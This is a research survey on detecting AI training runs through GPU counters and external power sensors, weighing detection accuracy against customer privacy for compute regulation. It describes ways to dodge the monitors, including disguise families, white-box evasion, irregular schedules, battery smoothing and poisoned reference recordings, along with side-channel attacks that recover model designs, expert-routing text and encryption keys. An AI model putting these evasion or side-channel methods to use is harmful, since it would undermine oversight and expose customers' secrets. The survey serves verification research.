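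The classifier's ability to transfer between GPU models is the most useful result for a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari fitted it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this with each model left out in turn. It made no errors on eight of the nine and very few on the B200. A regulator could therefore build one classifier from a variety of chips and use it at sites with newer hardware. Fitting it on a single GPU model worked less well, particularly when that model was a consumer card and the target was a data-centre chip. But the leave-one-out test varied the hardware more than the software, since many of the same programs ran on several GPUs.

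### Training that someone has tried to hide

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well the classifier withstood deception over five rounds. In each round, they devised new ways to hide training, measured how many got past the classifier, and then refitted it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work did badly against many of them and missed one completely. Once fitted to examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

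A real evader would presumably try something new, so the more informative test leaves one family out of the examples and checks whether the classifier recognises it. The average was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's inner workings. It fell to 92.2% when including the two families designed with that access.

The classifier's figure for unseen disguises is 95.2% or 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp later gave the average as 98.2%, which overstates its robustness. Rahman and Tajdari present 98.2% as their baseline without evasion. The number of runs behind that baseline suggests that it also covers disguised work, but if so, the classifier had probably been trained on the same kinds of disguise.

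Even those averages overstate how well the classifier would do against an evader, because they count each family equally and an evader would choose whichever worked best. Detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 families. It was 59% for one of the 18 designed without inside access, and 87% and 43% for the two designed with it. Rahman and Tajdari describe inside access as a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Such access may be easier to get than that suggests, because they also plan to publish their classifier so that others can attack it, and a determined developer could build a similar one using its own GPUs.

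A 43% detection rate could be enough to catch a training job lasting several weeks if the classifier missed windows at random. Alarms would then go off in about 43% of the job's windows, well above the 3% expected of honest inference. But the classifier might instead miss some jobs from beginning to end, and the provider would see nothing unusual in those.

The results for several GPUs are more encouraging, and matter more because nobody trains a frontier model on one chip. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training in each of four multi-GPU families it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the exchanges between chips, which are hard to suppress. Their nine counters do not include traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in a server, so the classifier presumably detected these exchanges through their effect on power and activity. However, none of the four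 families was designed with inside knowledge of the classifier, and none ran on more than eight GPUs.

### Earlier and more expensive methods

Computing centres were sorting jobs by telemetry before anyone proposed it for AI regulation. They wanted to schedule work better, save power and find faults. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (2021), which describes a large collection of monitoring logs from a university cluster, also lists "identifying policy violations" as a possible use of the data.

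Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, labelled 3,430 jobs from that cluster and invited others to classify them. Their own classifiers used seven GPU readings, sampled about nine times a second for a minute. In 93.0% of cases, their best random forest correctly identified which of 26 kinds of neural network was running. It was less accurate on the first minute of a job, probably because loading data looks much the same for every network.

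Tang and colleagues did not test whether telemetry can separate AI work from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite their study as earlier evidence that it can. All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the study did not test whether telemetry can tell training from inference either. It did find that coarse readings can reveal the design of a customer's model, which is more than a provider needs to know to spot training.

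More detailed counters can help answer narrower questions. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nsight Compute, a profiler that programmers normally use to find out why GPU code is slow. The profiler records what happens inside each small program that the GPU runs. The project's published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) checks whether a model running inference is at least as large, or at most as large, as claimed. The tests check whether the method can reject a claim that is off by a quarter. The method could help enforce a limit on model size, but it does not detect training.

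Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87% to 93% accurate and adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time. A job that normally takes one minute would take 13 to 54 minutes. No provider could slow a customer's jobs that much all the time, though a brief spot check might be tolerable. The accuracy figures are not comparable with the 98.2%, because the two methods are used to answer different questions.

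Both methods need untampered counter readings, which a provider cannot always get when the customer's own software reads the counters. Alternatives include sensors outside the machine and the timed puzzles of Monfared and colleagues.

Three of the method's four kinds of task are calculations that compete with the customer's job for different parts of the GPU. One searches for a number that satisfies a condition, another performs a long chain of steps that the GPU cannot do in parallel, and the third multiplies large matrices, much as AI models do. All three took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU, and a larger model generally caused a longer delay.

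The fourth task tests the memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for an answer that requires reading it. If the customer has moved the data out to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the experiment, this added an easily visible delay of more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion weights was too big to fit in memory alongside the test data, so the verifier could detect it from the delay.

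These tasks can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not what the chip is doing. Monfared and colleagues ran them alongside inference but did not try to distinguish inference from training, and left thresholds and error rates to future work. The three calculations also use power and slow the customer's work if they run continuously. The memory test causes little slowdown but occupies about three quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory, so it suits a chip that is supposed to be idle much better than one a customer is paying to use.

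### From eight chips to thousands

Rahman and Tajdari tested only one server at a time, with at most eight GPUs. The 38,000 H100s that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would fill 4,750 such servers, linked by networks the experiments did not include. The largest model they trained had 70 billion weights, and many frontier models are much bigger.

Scale could well make detection easier, because a large run has to coordinate thousands of chips, and the synchronised power swings that Vercellino and colleagues describe are hard to miss. More chips also give the provider more readings, but these are not independent. If the classifier mislabels an unusual program on one chip, it will probably mislabel it on all the others, and averaging over 38,000 chips will not correct the mistake.

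The narrow range of software tested is a bigger worry. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one ordinary program at a time, average accuracy was a reassuring 97.6%, but the missing program still came from the same collection. That collection has no data-processing pipelines, predictive analytics or services answering many users at once, and the customer with 60,000 chips says it is running such a service. The 3.06% false-alarm rate was measured on tidy inference jobs and might not apply to it. A provider would have to measure the rate again on its own customers' ordinary work, which requires knowing what some of those customers were really running.

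The hardware was also less varied than what cloud companies rent out. All nine GPUs came from Nvidia, while Google and Amazon also offer their own chips, and other companies use AMD or Huawei chips. These other chips have different counters, so a provider using them would need new data and probably a new classifier.

Reinforcement learning raises a more basic difficulty because it mixes inference with training. None of the 867 training runs used it. Suppose a model repeatedly spends four minutes generating answers and one minute learning from them. Most half-minute windows would contain only inference, and a classifier would be correct to label them that way. But a provider that judged the job by the majority of its windows would call it inference, even though its purpose is to change the model.

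Developers can also generate the answers on one group of chips and update the weights on another. The first group then only runs inference, and its readings may resemble those of a chatbot with many users. To recognise the project as training, the provider would have to notice that the second group keeps sending new weights to the first. It would also need a rule on whether the computation used to generate answers counts towards the legal limit, since this can be most of the total.

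### Training is not the same as prohibited training

The classifier's 867 examples of training include small image-recognition models and adjustments to old language models. Almost no one wants to ban these, but the classifier gives them the same label it would give a frontier model. The provider therefore has to combine the classifier's alarm with other records before applying a rule.

This works best for a limit on computation. At the full 16-bit rate, the customer with 60,000 H100s could perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If the classifier labelled a tenth of the chip-hours as training, that training could have used at most 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the limit. The provider could then clear a customer it could not clear from billing records alone. But if the customer had disguised its training and the classifier had caught only 43% of it, the real share would be 23%, and training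 could have used up to about 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the limit.

Better classifiers would not help much with a rule about a model's data or purpose, and none of these experiments removes the limit that Heim and colleagues described in 2024. Tang and colleagues came closest, because their 26 kinds of network included SchNet and DimeNet, both designed to predict the properties of molecules. A provider that recognised one of these would learn something about the customer's field, but not what the customer meant to do with the model.

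## Measuring power from outside the machine

A GPU's built-in counters are of little use to a provider renting out a bare-metal server, because the customer controls the software that reads them. They are also of little use to a regulator that distrusts the provider. A customer can also run a job in encrypted memory that the machine's operator cannot read. In all these cases the chips still draw current through a cable, and a sensor on the cable can record it without using the machine's software.

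*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two practical advantages of external sensors. Data centres can add them to chips they already own, whereas a flaw in a chip's own security features may be impossible to repair after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Whoever does the checking can also buy the sensors from a supplier they trust, which may not be possible with the chips.

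The sensors need protection too. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cases, inspections of a random sample, and searches for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The owner of the chips, in turn, worries that a sensor might contain spying equipment, so Baker and colleagues would keep the sensors off the internet, have inspectors read the logs on site under supervision, and let the owner examine a random sample of the sensors. A cloud provider checking a tenant needs fewer of these precautions, because it controls the building and the tenant normally doesn't go there.

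### What a current probe records

Both experiments that measured real chips from outside used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that clips around a power cable. When the current in the cable changes, the magnetic field around it changes too, which produces a small voltage in the coil. The coil does not touch the GPU's circuits or slow the job.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped the coil around the supply wires of an Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second, while Rahman and Tajdari read their nine on-chip counters once a second. The coil measures only one signal, but the record is very detailed and may itself leak information about the customer's model.

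The coil responds only to changing current, and this probe cannot detect fluctuations slower than 34 cycles a second. It therefore cannot measure the total energy a chip uses, although slower rhythms still show up as changes in the strength of the fast fluctuations. Kimpson, who used the same kind of probe, notes that it also misses the current a GPU draws through the slot connecting it to the server.

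### Recognising training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion weights. They ran each model in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training with gradient accumulation. They also recorded 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including sorting numbers and leaving the chip idle. They made ten five-second recordings of each model in each mode and of each non-AI activity, 930 in total, all from a single H200.

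Their classifier was a two-stage random forest, like Rahman and Tajdari's. It used 30 features, 22 of which described how the signal was divided between slow and fast fluctuations. The rest described the signal's shape over time, such as how regularly it repeated. None depended on the absolute strength of the current. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on models not used to train it, it labelled 97% of recordings correctly as training, inference or non-AI work. Always guessing the most common label would have been correct 55% of the time.

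The inference recordings contained only forward passes over batches of text, similar to prefill. They did not include decode, which a chatbot has to do for every answer. Gargiulo and Kulp used the same batch sizes for training and inference, so the classifier could not tell the two apart by batch size alone. They also made sure every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. A job that updates its weights less than once every five seconds would need longer recordings.

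They then reshaped the training program in four ways to make it look like inference, which added 680 recordings. To test the classifier on an unfamiliar disguise, they fitted it to three and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but between 48% and 88% under the hardest one, which mixed LoRA with a large amount of inference.

The dip in current during an optimiser update is too short to have much effect on features calculated over five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the dip directly, which raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. But they designed this rule after studying that disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

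The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same training. If those losses applied to a large run on H100s, a job that normally takes 38,000 chips for 90 days would need 53,000 to 124,000 chips for the same period. The extra chips would appear on the provider's bill. The hardest disguise relies on LoRA, which limits how training can change a model and so suits adapting an existing model better than building a new one.

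### Learning only what is permitted

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss training that looks different from those examples. Kimpson's method learns only from permitted work. The customer declares every kind of job it will run, the verifier records the signature of each one, and anything that looks different sets off an alarm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had discussed using such signatures, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried this with sensors outside the chip.

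Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted activities were prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson trained an isolation forest on recordings of these activities. This method repeatedly divides the data at random and treats a recording as unusual if only a few divisions separate it from the rest. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the five-second windows in further recordings of permitted work exceeded it. To avoid reacting to every odd window, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

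The method flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including training disguised in any of five ways. Kimpson also hid short bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that were recorded in full. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

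During 8.8 hours of permitted work, the monitor raised one false alarm. At that rate, a data centre with a probe on each of 10,000 GPUs would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour. This estimate is based on a single alarm, so the real rate could be much higher or lower. The chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm went off. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of inference. There were no false alarms in that time, but the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 6.3 per chip per hour, or 63,000 an hour across 10,000 chips.

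A verifier might reduce this burden by ignoring alarms from isolated chips, since a frontier training run would presumably set off thousands of probes together. But a routine software update might do the same, and Kimpson tested only one GPU.

An alarm means the chip is doing something undeclared, which may not be training. Undeclared non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares such alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to questions before anyone concludes that a country has broken the rules.

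### When the monitor fails silently

Kimpson's method depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. If a customer secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal or set its alarm threshold too high. In Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in the recordings used to set the threshold was enough to make the monitor miss a disguised run. The monitor also raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

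An honest mistake can have the same effect. Kimpson fitted one version of the monitor only to decode, but set its threshold using both decode and idle recordings. The idle recordings scored as unusual, which raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts of training. When Kimpson left idle out of both the fitting and the threshold recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which made it useless, though the verifier would have noticed the problem.

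A verifier can test the monitor by running some training itself and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training runs, while the version that missed the 188 bursts flagged only 0.17% of them. But when the recordings used to set the threshold included a little training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. The test therefore has to include training that is as hard to recognise as anything the customer might hide.

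The reference recordings create a privacy problem for a cloud provider, which has to know that a recording contains only permitted work but has promised not to look at the code. The customer with 60,000 chips may also run several models and replace them often, and the provider would need new recordings each time. Power readings can drift even when the work stays the same. With only a few minutes from a single session as the reference, Kimpson's method flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the original session.

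Classifiers that learn from examples of training have trouble with unfamiliar permitted work too. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested it on the new ones. The version fitted to ordinary work missed one disguised run completely. The version that had also learned from disguised training caught that run, but it labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. On Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, Kimpson's copy was 91% accurate and the original 97%, so some of the errors may come from the copy. Even so, a provider would be unwise to base an accusation on a classifier it had not tested on the customer's kind of work.

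### One meter for many chips

Putting a probe on every chip would require 60,000 probes for a single large customer. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering all data-centre AI chips could require millions of devices, and suggest one sensor per server rack as a cheaper but less precise alternative. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a shared meter at the rack or on the supply to a whole facility.

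The synchronised power swings of a large training run come roughly once a second, as the chips alternate between heavy computation and exchanging results. This rhythm does not stay constant. Every chip has to wait for the slowest, so an overheating GPU or a congested network can change the length of each step. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

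score = (total strength along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

A training run gets a high score because its power draw fluctuates strongly at a frequency that changes only gradually. Inference on many requests produces fluctuations across a wide range of frequencies, so no gradually changing frequency stays strong for long.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated power readings. In the main test, one large job used 90% of the peak power allotted to AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The method detected at least 96% of large training runs, however much their rhythm drifted, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The method still detected every run when the large job's share was cut to 20%.

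The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. An ordinary billing meter that records a total every half hour would be useless. A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day from each meter, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results from many windows to decide whether a training run was taking place. They simulated eight ways to hide training and found that only very irregular schedules concealed much of it. The most effective schedule hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. When they trained a small language model on this schedule, it needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.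 They do not know whether a frontier model would need a similar increase.

Large batteries are a more serious difficulty. A data centre may install them to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand, and they could smooth out the rhythm before it reaches the meter. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips, or one on the batteries.

The power draw of some permitted jobs, such as prefill-only servers and large batches of inference that nobody is waiting for, may have a similar rhythm. A shared meter also cannot show which tenant is responsible, so the provider would have to meter each customer's racks separately to find out.

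These results are promising, but they need confirmation in a real data centre. The training simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference simulation themselves and did not check it against recorded power use. Tests on one chip cannot confirm the results, because the deepest dips in power come from many chips pausing together. On a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, the rhythm changed power use by only about 0.4%.

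### How much computation ran

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP applies to an amount of computation, so a verifier might hope to calculate it from an electricity meter. Baker and colleagues express the calculation as:

total operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

The verifier estimates the total number of operations by multiplying the energy the chip uses at each moment by the number of operations it performs per joule, then adding up the results. But the number of operations per joule depends on what the chip is calculating. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of this on an A100. Operations on 8-bit zeros used the least energy, about 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and operations on 32-bit numbers used the most, 19.5 picojoules each.

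Knowing the number format narrows this range but does not remove it. With 16-bit numbers, an operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some values make more of the chip's transistors switch. So 1,000 joules of 16-bit arithmetic could represent from 4.6 × 10¹⁴ to 9.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. A verifier has to allow for the possibility that the declared work used a lot of energy. If it used little, the customer could have used the remaining energy for hidden work.

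Kimpson and colleagues call the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out β. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, so β = 1 means a whole machine's worth of hidden work. β is the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP ÷ F] ÷ r_hidden

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the fraction of the machine's capacity that declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. ΔP is the uncertainty in the power the chip uses for things other than calculation, and F is the chip's peak number of operations per second. γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one, so γ is 2 for 8-bit work hidden among 16-bit work.

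More declared work makes it easier to hide extra energy use but leaves less time for hidden work. The worst case is where the energy and capacity limits meet, at h = 0.42. At that point, the energy limit is [0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13] ÷ 0.51, with energies in picojoules, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, both of which come to 1.16.

At β = 1.16, the meter cannot rule out about 28 hours' worth of full-speed 16-bit computation per machine per day. This can exceed 24 hours because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The figure assumes that every condition favours the cheater at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. Kimpson and colleagues therefore ran pairs of jobs that did the same declared work and used almost the same energy, with extra computation hidden in one of them. They hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity, about ten hours' worth a day, without failing the energy test.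 The true maximum for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Further checks and assumptions reduce β. Each row of the table also includes the conditions above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden work it cannot rule out, in full-speed hours per machine per day |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 | 28 |
| Energy per declared operation, from rerunning the work at a known clock speed and pattern of memory use | 0.34 | 8 |
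| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two AI jobs that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 0.071 | 1.7 |
| The chip was already loaded and active throughout | 0.059 | 1.4 |

The reduction to 0.34 requires a trustworthy reading of the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready method for getting one. Without that reading, β stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns the declared work. The much larger improvement to 0.071 comes from an assumption about hidden work, which the verifier cannot inspect. Therefore, 0.059 is a best case that no verifier could achieve today.

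If the A100 results also held for H100s, the customer with 60,000 of them could hide up to 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at β = 0.41, nearly twice the US limit. At β = 0.059 the figure would be 2.7 × 10²⁵, below that limit but above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. These estimates are rough because Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out the bound for several machines together. They also took their energy readings from a counter on the chip. An external meter would include power supply losses and some of the energy used for cooling, which would add uncertainty.

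Power readings are much better for identifying the kind of work a machine is doing than for estimating the maximum amount. Training has a pattern of computation, communication and updates that a developer can hide only by making it slower or less efficient. But the energy used per operation can vary widely without any such penalty.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the amount of computation without converting joules into operations. The verifier counts the hours in which chips were active and subtracts the hours the declared work would have taken if run efficiently. Any hours left over need an explanation. But utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, so an honest customer with slow software could appear to be hiding something.

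A provider could instead use power readings like telemetry, to estimate the maximum share of chip-hours that could have gone to training. If its classifier caught only 48% of training, the worst result for Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest disguise, the provider could clear the customer with 60,000 H100s only if the classifier flagged less than about 10% of the chip-hours, again assuming the full 16-bit rate.

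## What telemetry reveals about a customer

Power readings and GPU counters contain none of a customer's code, data or weights, but someone may still be able to work out a model's hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers) from them. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine counters as "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because they measure physical effects such as heat and power use "without accessing model weights, training data, or hyperparameters". That is a fair description of what the monitoring software reads, but security researchers have used physical traces like these, which they call side channels, to recover the designs of AI models, the weights of a small one, and encryption keys.

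### The design of a model

The experiment closest to a provider's own monitoring used two of the same nine counters, power and temperature. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) read them about seven times a second on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, with only an ordinary user's permissions. The paper considers one customer spying on another, because the sensors cover the whole chip even when a provider has divided it between customers. Its software used two minutes of readings to identify, with an average accuracy of 89%, which of four families of language model was running. In the two families with more than one member, it always got the number of layers or attention heads (the parts of a layer that relate words to one another) right. Running other jobs on the same chip made little difference.

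However, the software was choosing among eight public models that it had learned to recognise. A developer's unreleased design would not be among them, so the software could at best name the public model that the design most resembled. Even that might embarrass a customer that advertises its own model but runs a lightly modified public one.

Faster sensors can reveal the designs of unfamiliar neural networks. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and worked out the exact sequence of operations in 40 of 64 test networks. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used an antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. It worked from up to six metres away, and also through a wall. On networks new to their software, they identified layer types with 97.6% accuracy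 and layer settings with 94.0%.

Both teams studied networks that fit on one GPU, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model spread across thousands. Both also got their best results after practising on the same type of GPU as the target. A cloud provider can easily do this because it owns the cables, the building and plenty of identical chips.

### Weights, text and encryption keys

Weights are much harder to recover than a design. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe over the exposed silicon of a small Nvidia computer and took 20 billion readings a second. They extracted weights only from a two-layer network, and they needed to know its inputs. They also picked up signals from a language model on a larger GPU a metre away, through glass, but describe this as exploratory. Customers who fine-tune a public model with LoRA may be more exposed than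 the model's size suggests, because a thief needs only the small set of weights the customer changed.

A common type of language model, called a mixture of experts, can leak the text it processes. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the chosen experts. On 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. Randomly replacing some of the expert choices made the decoder less accurate but did not prevent it from recovering text.

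Nuriyev and Kulp gave their decoder the list of experts directly, so they did not show that anyone could obtain the list from a power cable. *MoEcho* (2025) partly fills this gap by describing attacks that recovered users' inputs and a model's responses from traces the experts left on a processor or GPU, including performance counters. Nuriyev and Kulp advise companies to protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text itself.

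Counters have also exposed secrets on machines that encrypt a customer's memory to keep the provider out. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues found 228 processor counters that the host could still read while a protected virtual machine ran on AMD hardware. They used these counters to recover a 4096-bit RSA private key, of the kind that secures internet connections, in less than eight minutes. AMD had declared such counters out of scope, reasoning that they show which code is running and that the code is rarely secret.

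Intel hides these counters from the host, but *TELESCOPE* describes how to read them from a neighbouring core that shares the same hardware. The attack recovered a 2048-bit RSA key with less than one bit wrong on average. *UncoreBleed* reports recovering pictures and RSA keys from SGX, another of Intel's protected environments.

These attacks go far beyond routine monitoring, such as reading nine GPU counters once a second. Gast and colleagues needed full control of the host, and they interrupted the virtual machine after single instructions and read the counters each time. A cloud provider also has full control of the host, so the customer has to trust it not to carry out such an attack.

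### What a provider learns without attacking anything

If a developer that has rented 5,000 chips for a year orders 60,000 for 90 days, the provider can infer from the order that the developer is probably about to train a much larger model. Telemetry then shows when the training starts, how often it crashes, and when it ends. If the same customer's inference grows soon afterwards, the customer has probably launched the model or is about to. The growth also gives the provider an early idea of how well the product is selling.

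A rival could even estimate the size of the new model. At 34% utilisation, 60,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. If the rival assumes 20 training tokens per weight, it would estimate that the model has about 1.2 trillion weights. The estimate could be badly wrong but still be useful to a company planning a competing release.

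What telemetry reveals matters because some cloud providers compete with their customers or have close financial ties to companies that do. Providers already have much of this information because they bill for the chips and monitor power for maintenance. A compliance check would add an hour-by-hour record of when each customer trains. The regulator wants that record, but it is also what a competitor would most like to see, so any classifier that produces it also creates commercially sensitive information.

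### How much detail a check needs

Oversight and privacy conflict less for models and text. Gargiulo and Kulp also thinned their recordings of supply current to see how much detail their classifier needed. Cutting the sampling rate 256-fold, from about ten million readings a second to 38,000, lowered accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%, or from about 32 mistakes to 50 on their 930 recordings. The lowest accuracy was 92.1%, at twice the reduced rate, so some of the variation is probably chance. Thinning did so little harm because nearly all the signal's power lay at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second.

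Gargiulo and Kulp tried thinned recordings only on undisguised work. They added a rule to catch their hardest disguise, and it distinguishes an optimiser update from an idle chip partly by the idle chip's high-frequency noise, including a tone at 500,000 cycles a second. Thinned recordings could not contain that tone, so the rule would probably need redesigning.

Whether the thinning would protect the customer depends on the secret. Other experiments have already recovered model designs at similar or lower rates.

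| Readings per second | Signal | What researchers recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine GPU counters | Whether the job is training | Rahman and Tajdari |
| 7 | GPU power and temperature | Model family and size, among known candidates | Chaudhuri and colleagues |
| 10,000, after thinning | Radio emissions | Design of unfamiliar networks | Xiao and colleagues |
| 38,000, after thinning | Supply current | Whether the job is training, inference or non-AI work | Gargiulo and Kulp |
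| 47,000 | Magnetic field at the power cable | Design of unfamiliar networks | Maia and colleagues |
| 20 billion | Emissions at the chip's surface | Weights of a two-layer network | Horvath and colleagues |

Xiao and colleagues downsampled their signal 800-fold before reconstructing anything. Maia and colleagues warned that sampling below 47,000 times a second would make short operations hard to detect, so sampling 38,000 times a second might make a spy's results less accurate, but it would not keep the design secret.

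Nobody appears to have tested whether weights or text can be recovered from signals thinned this much. Recovering weights seems unlikely. When Horvath and colleagues attacked a chip running at 920 million clock cycles a second, they took more than 20 readings per cycle. Taking 38,000 readings a second from that chip would give one reading about every 24,000 cycles.

How much telemetry reveals about text is less clear, but we can calculate a limit. Suppose each of the nine counters delivers 16 bits once a second, for a total of 144 bits, while the chip processes 2,000 tokens. That is about 0.07 bits per token. The model that Nuriyev and Kulp studied has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes up to 17.6 bits. Ordinary text is predictable and needs fewer, but no decoder could recover more than fragments from readings this infrequent.

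At 38,000 readings a second, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 300 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that a token's expert choices contain at most 206 bits, so the limit no longer rules out recovering the text. Recovering it might still be very hard, especially when a chip handles many users' requests together and their signals mix.

A provider worried about leaking text should therefore sample about once a second, which is enough for the on-chip classifier, instead of stopping at a 256-fold reduction. Even then, a model's design would remain exposed, because it consists of a few facts that affect the readings all day, and a spy can average the readings over weeks. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, hopes that power and network metering will preserve privacy but is unsure how fine-grained it can be. On present evidence,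 one reading a second looks reasonably safe for text and weights, and no faster rate has a comparable safety margin.

### Collecting less, and what that costs

Coarse sampling protects a customer best when the sensor itself cannot record anything finer. If a provider records ten million readings a second and promises to discard most of them later, the detailed recording exists until then. An electronic filter ahead of the recorder would permanently remove the fast part of the signal. But the verifier would then miss brief events, such as the optimiser dip, that it may need to catch well-hidden training.

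Another approach is to blur the readings. *TEEcorrelate* (2025) describes a defence for protected machines that keeps each reported counter within 1,024 of its true value. The host can still balance loads and notice unusual activity, but attacks that took between 0.58 and 429 seconds now take between 1 and 775.6 days. The estimated slowdown is below 0.09%. The same method might also suit GPU counters, but someone would first have to check that a classifier that identifies training still works on the blurred values.

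Both options are less drastic than switching counters off. Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that customers with sensitive work should disable telemetry, but that would also leave the provider's classifier without data. TU Graz, where Gast and colleagues did much of their work, points out that cloud companies rely on processor counters to monitor performance and that some malware defences use them too.

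A provider could also run the classifier in a sealed box beside the machines and export only its label. The box might take in 50 million current readings over five seconds and send out one word, "training" or "inference". The customer could insist on a very slow outgoing line because, as Gloria Z notes, a cable's bandwidth physically limits how much data anyone can smuggle out through it.

Even one label every 30 seconds adds up to 259,200 entries per chip over 90 days, and those entries would show a competitor exactly when training stopped. The box could instead add up the flagged chip-hours and report only whether they might have exceeded the legal limit. The provider would then learn only that yes-or-no answer, and would learn it late. A developer that had split its run among three providers would get a "no" from all three boxes.

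Exporting only a result also makes mistakes harder to correct. A customer that disputes an alarm will want someone to examine the readings behind it. One compromise would be to keep those readings on site for a few weeks in storage that neither side can open alone.

Deleting telemetry soon after collection limits the damage from a theft or a curious employee. Enforcing a rule on computation requires only a running total for the period the rule covers, so the provider could delete the individual readings after a day or two. But it could not then recheck them when somebody discovers a new way to disguise computation.

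Keeping telemetry away from sales staff and the provider's own AI developers takes little effort and doesn't weaken the check, but customers can't see whether the provider keeps its promise to do so. The engineers who run the cluster still need live power and temperature readings, and the sales team already knows the size of the order from negotiating the contract.

An independent company could hold the readings instead, and tell the provider and the regulator only what they need to know. If it worked for several providers, it could also add up a customer's usage across them and detect a training run split among them. But it would hold the training schedules of competing developers in one place, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It also could not stop a dishonest provider from learning a good deal on its own, because the provider still has to meter electricity to run the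 building.

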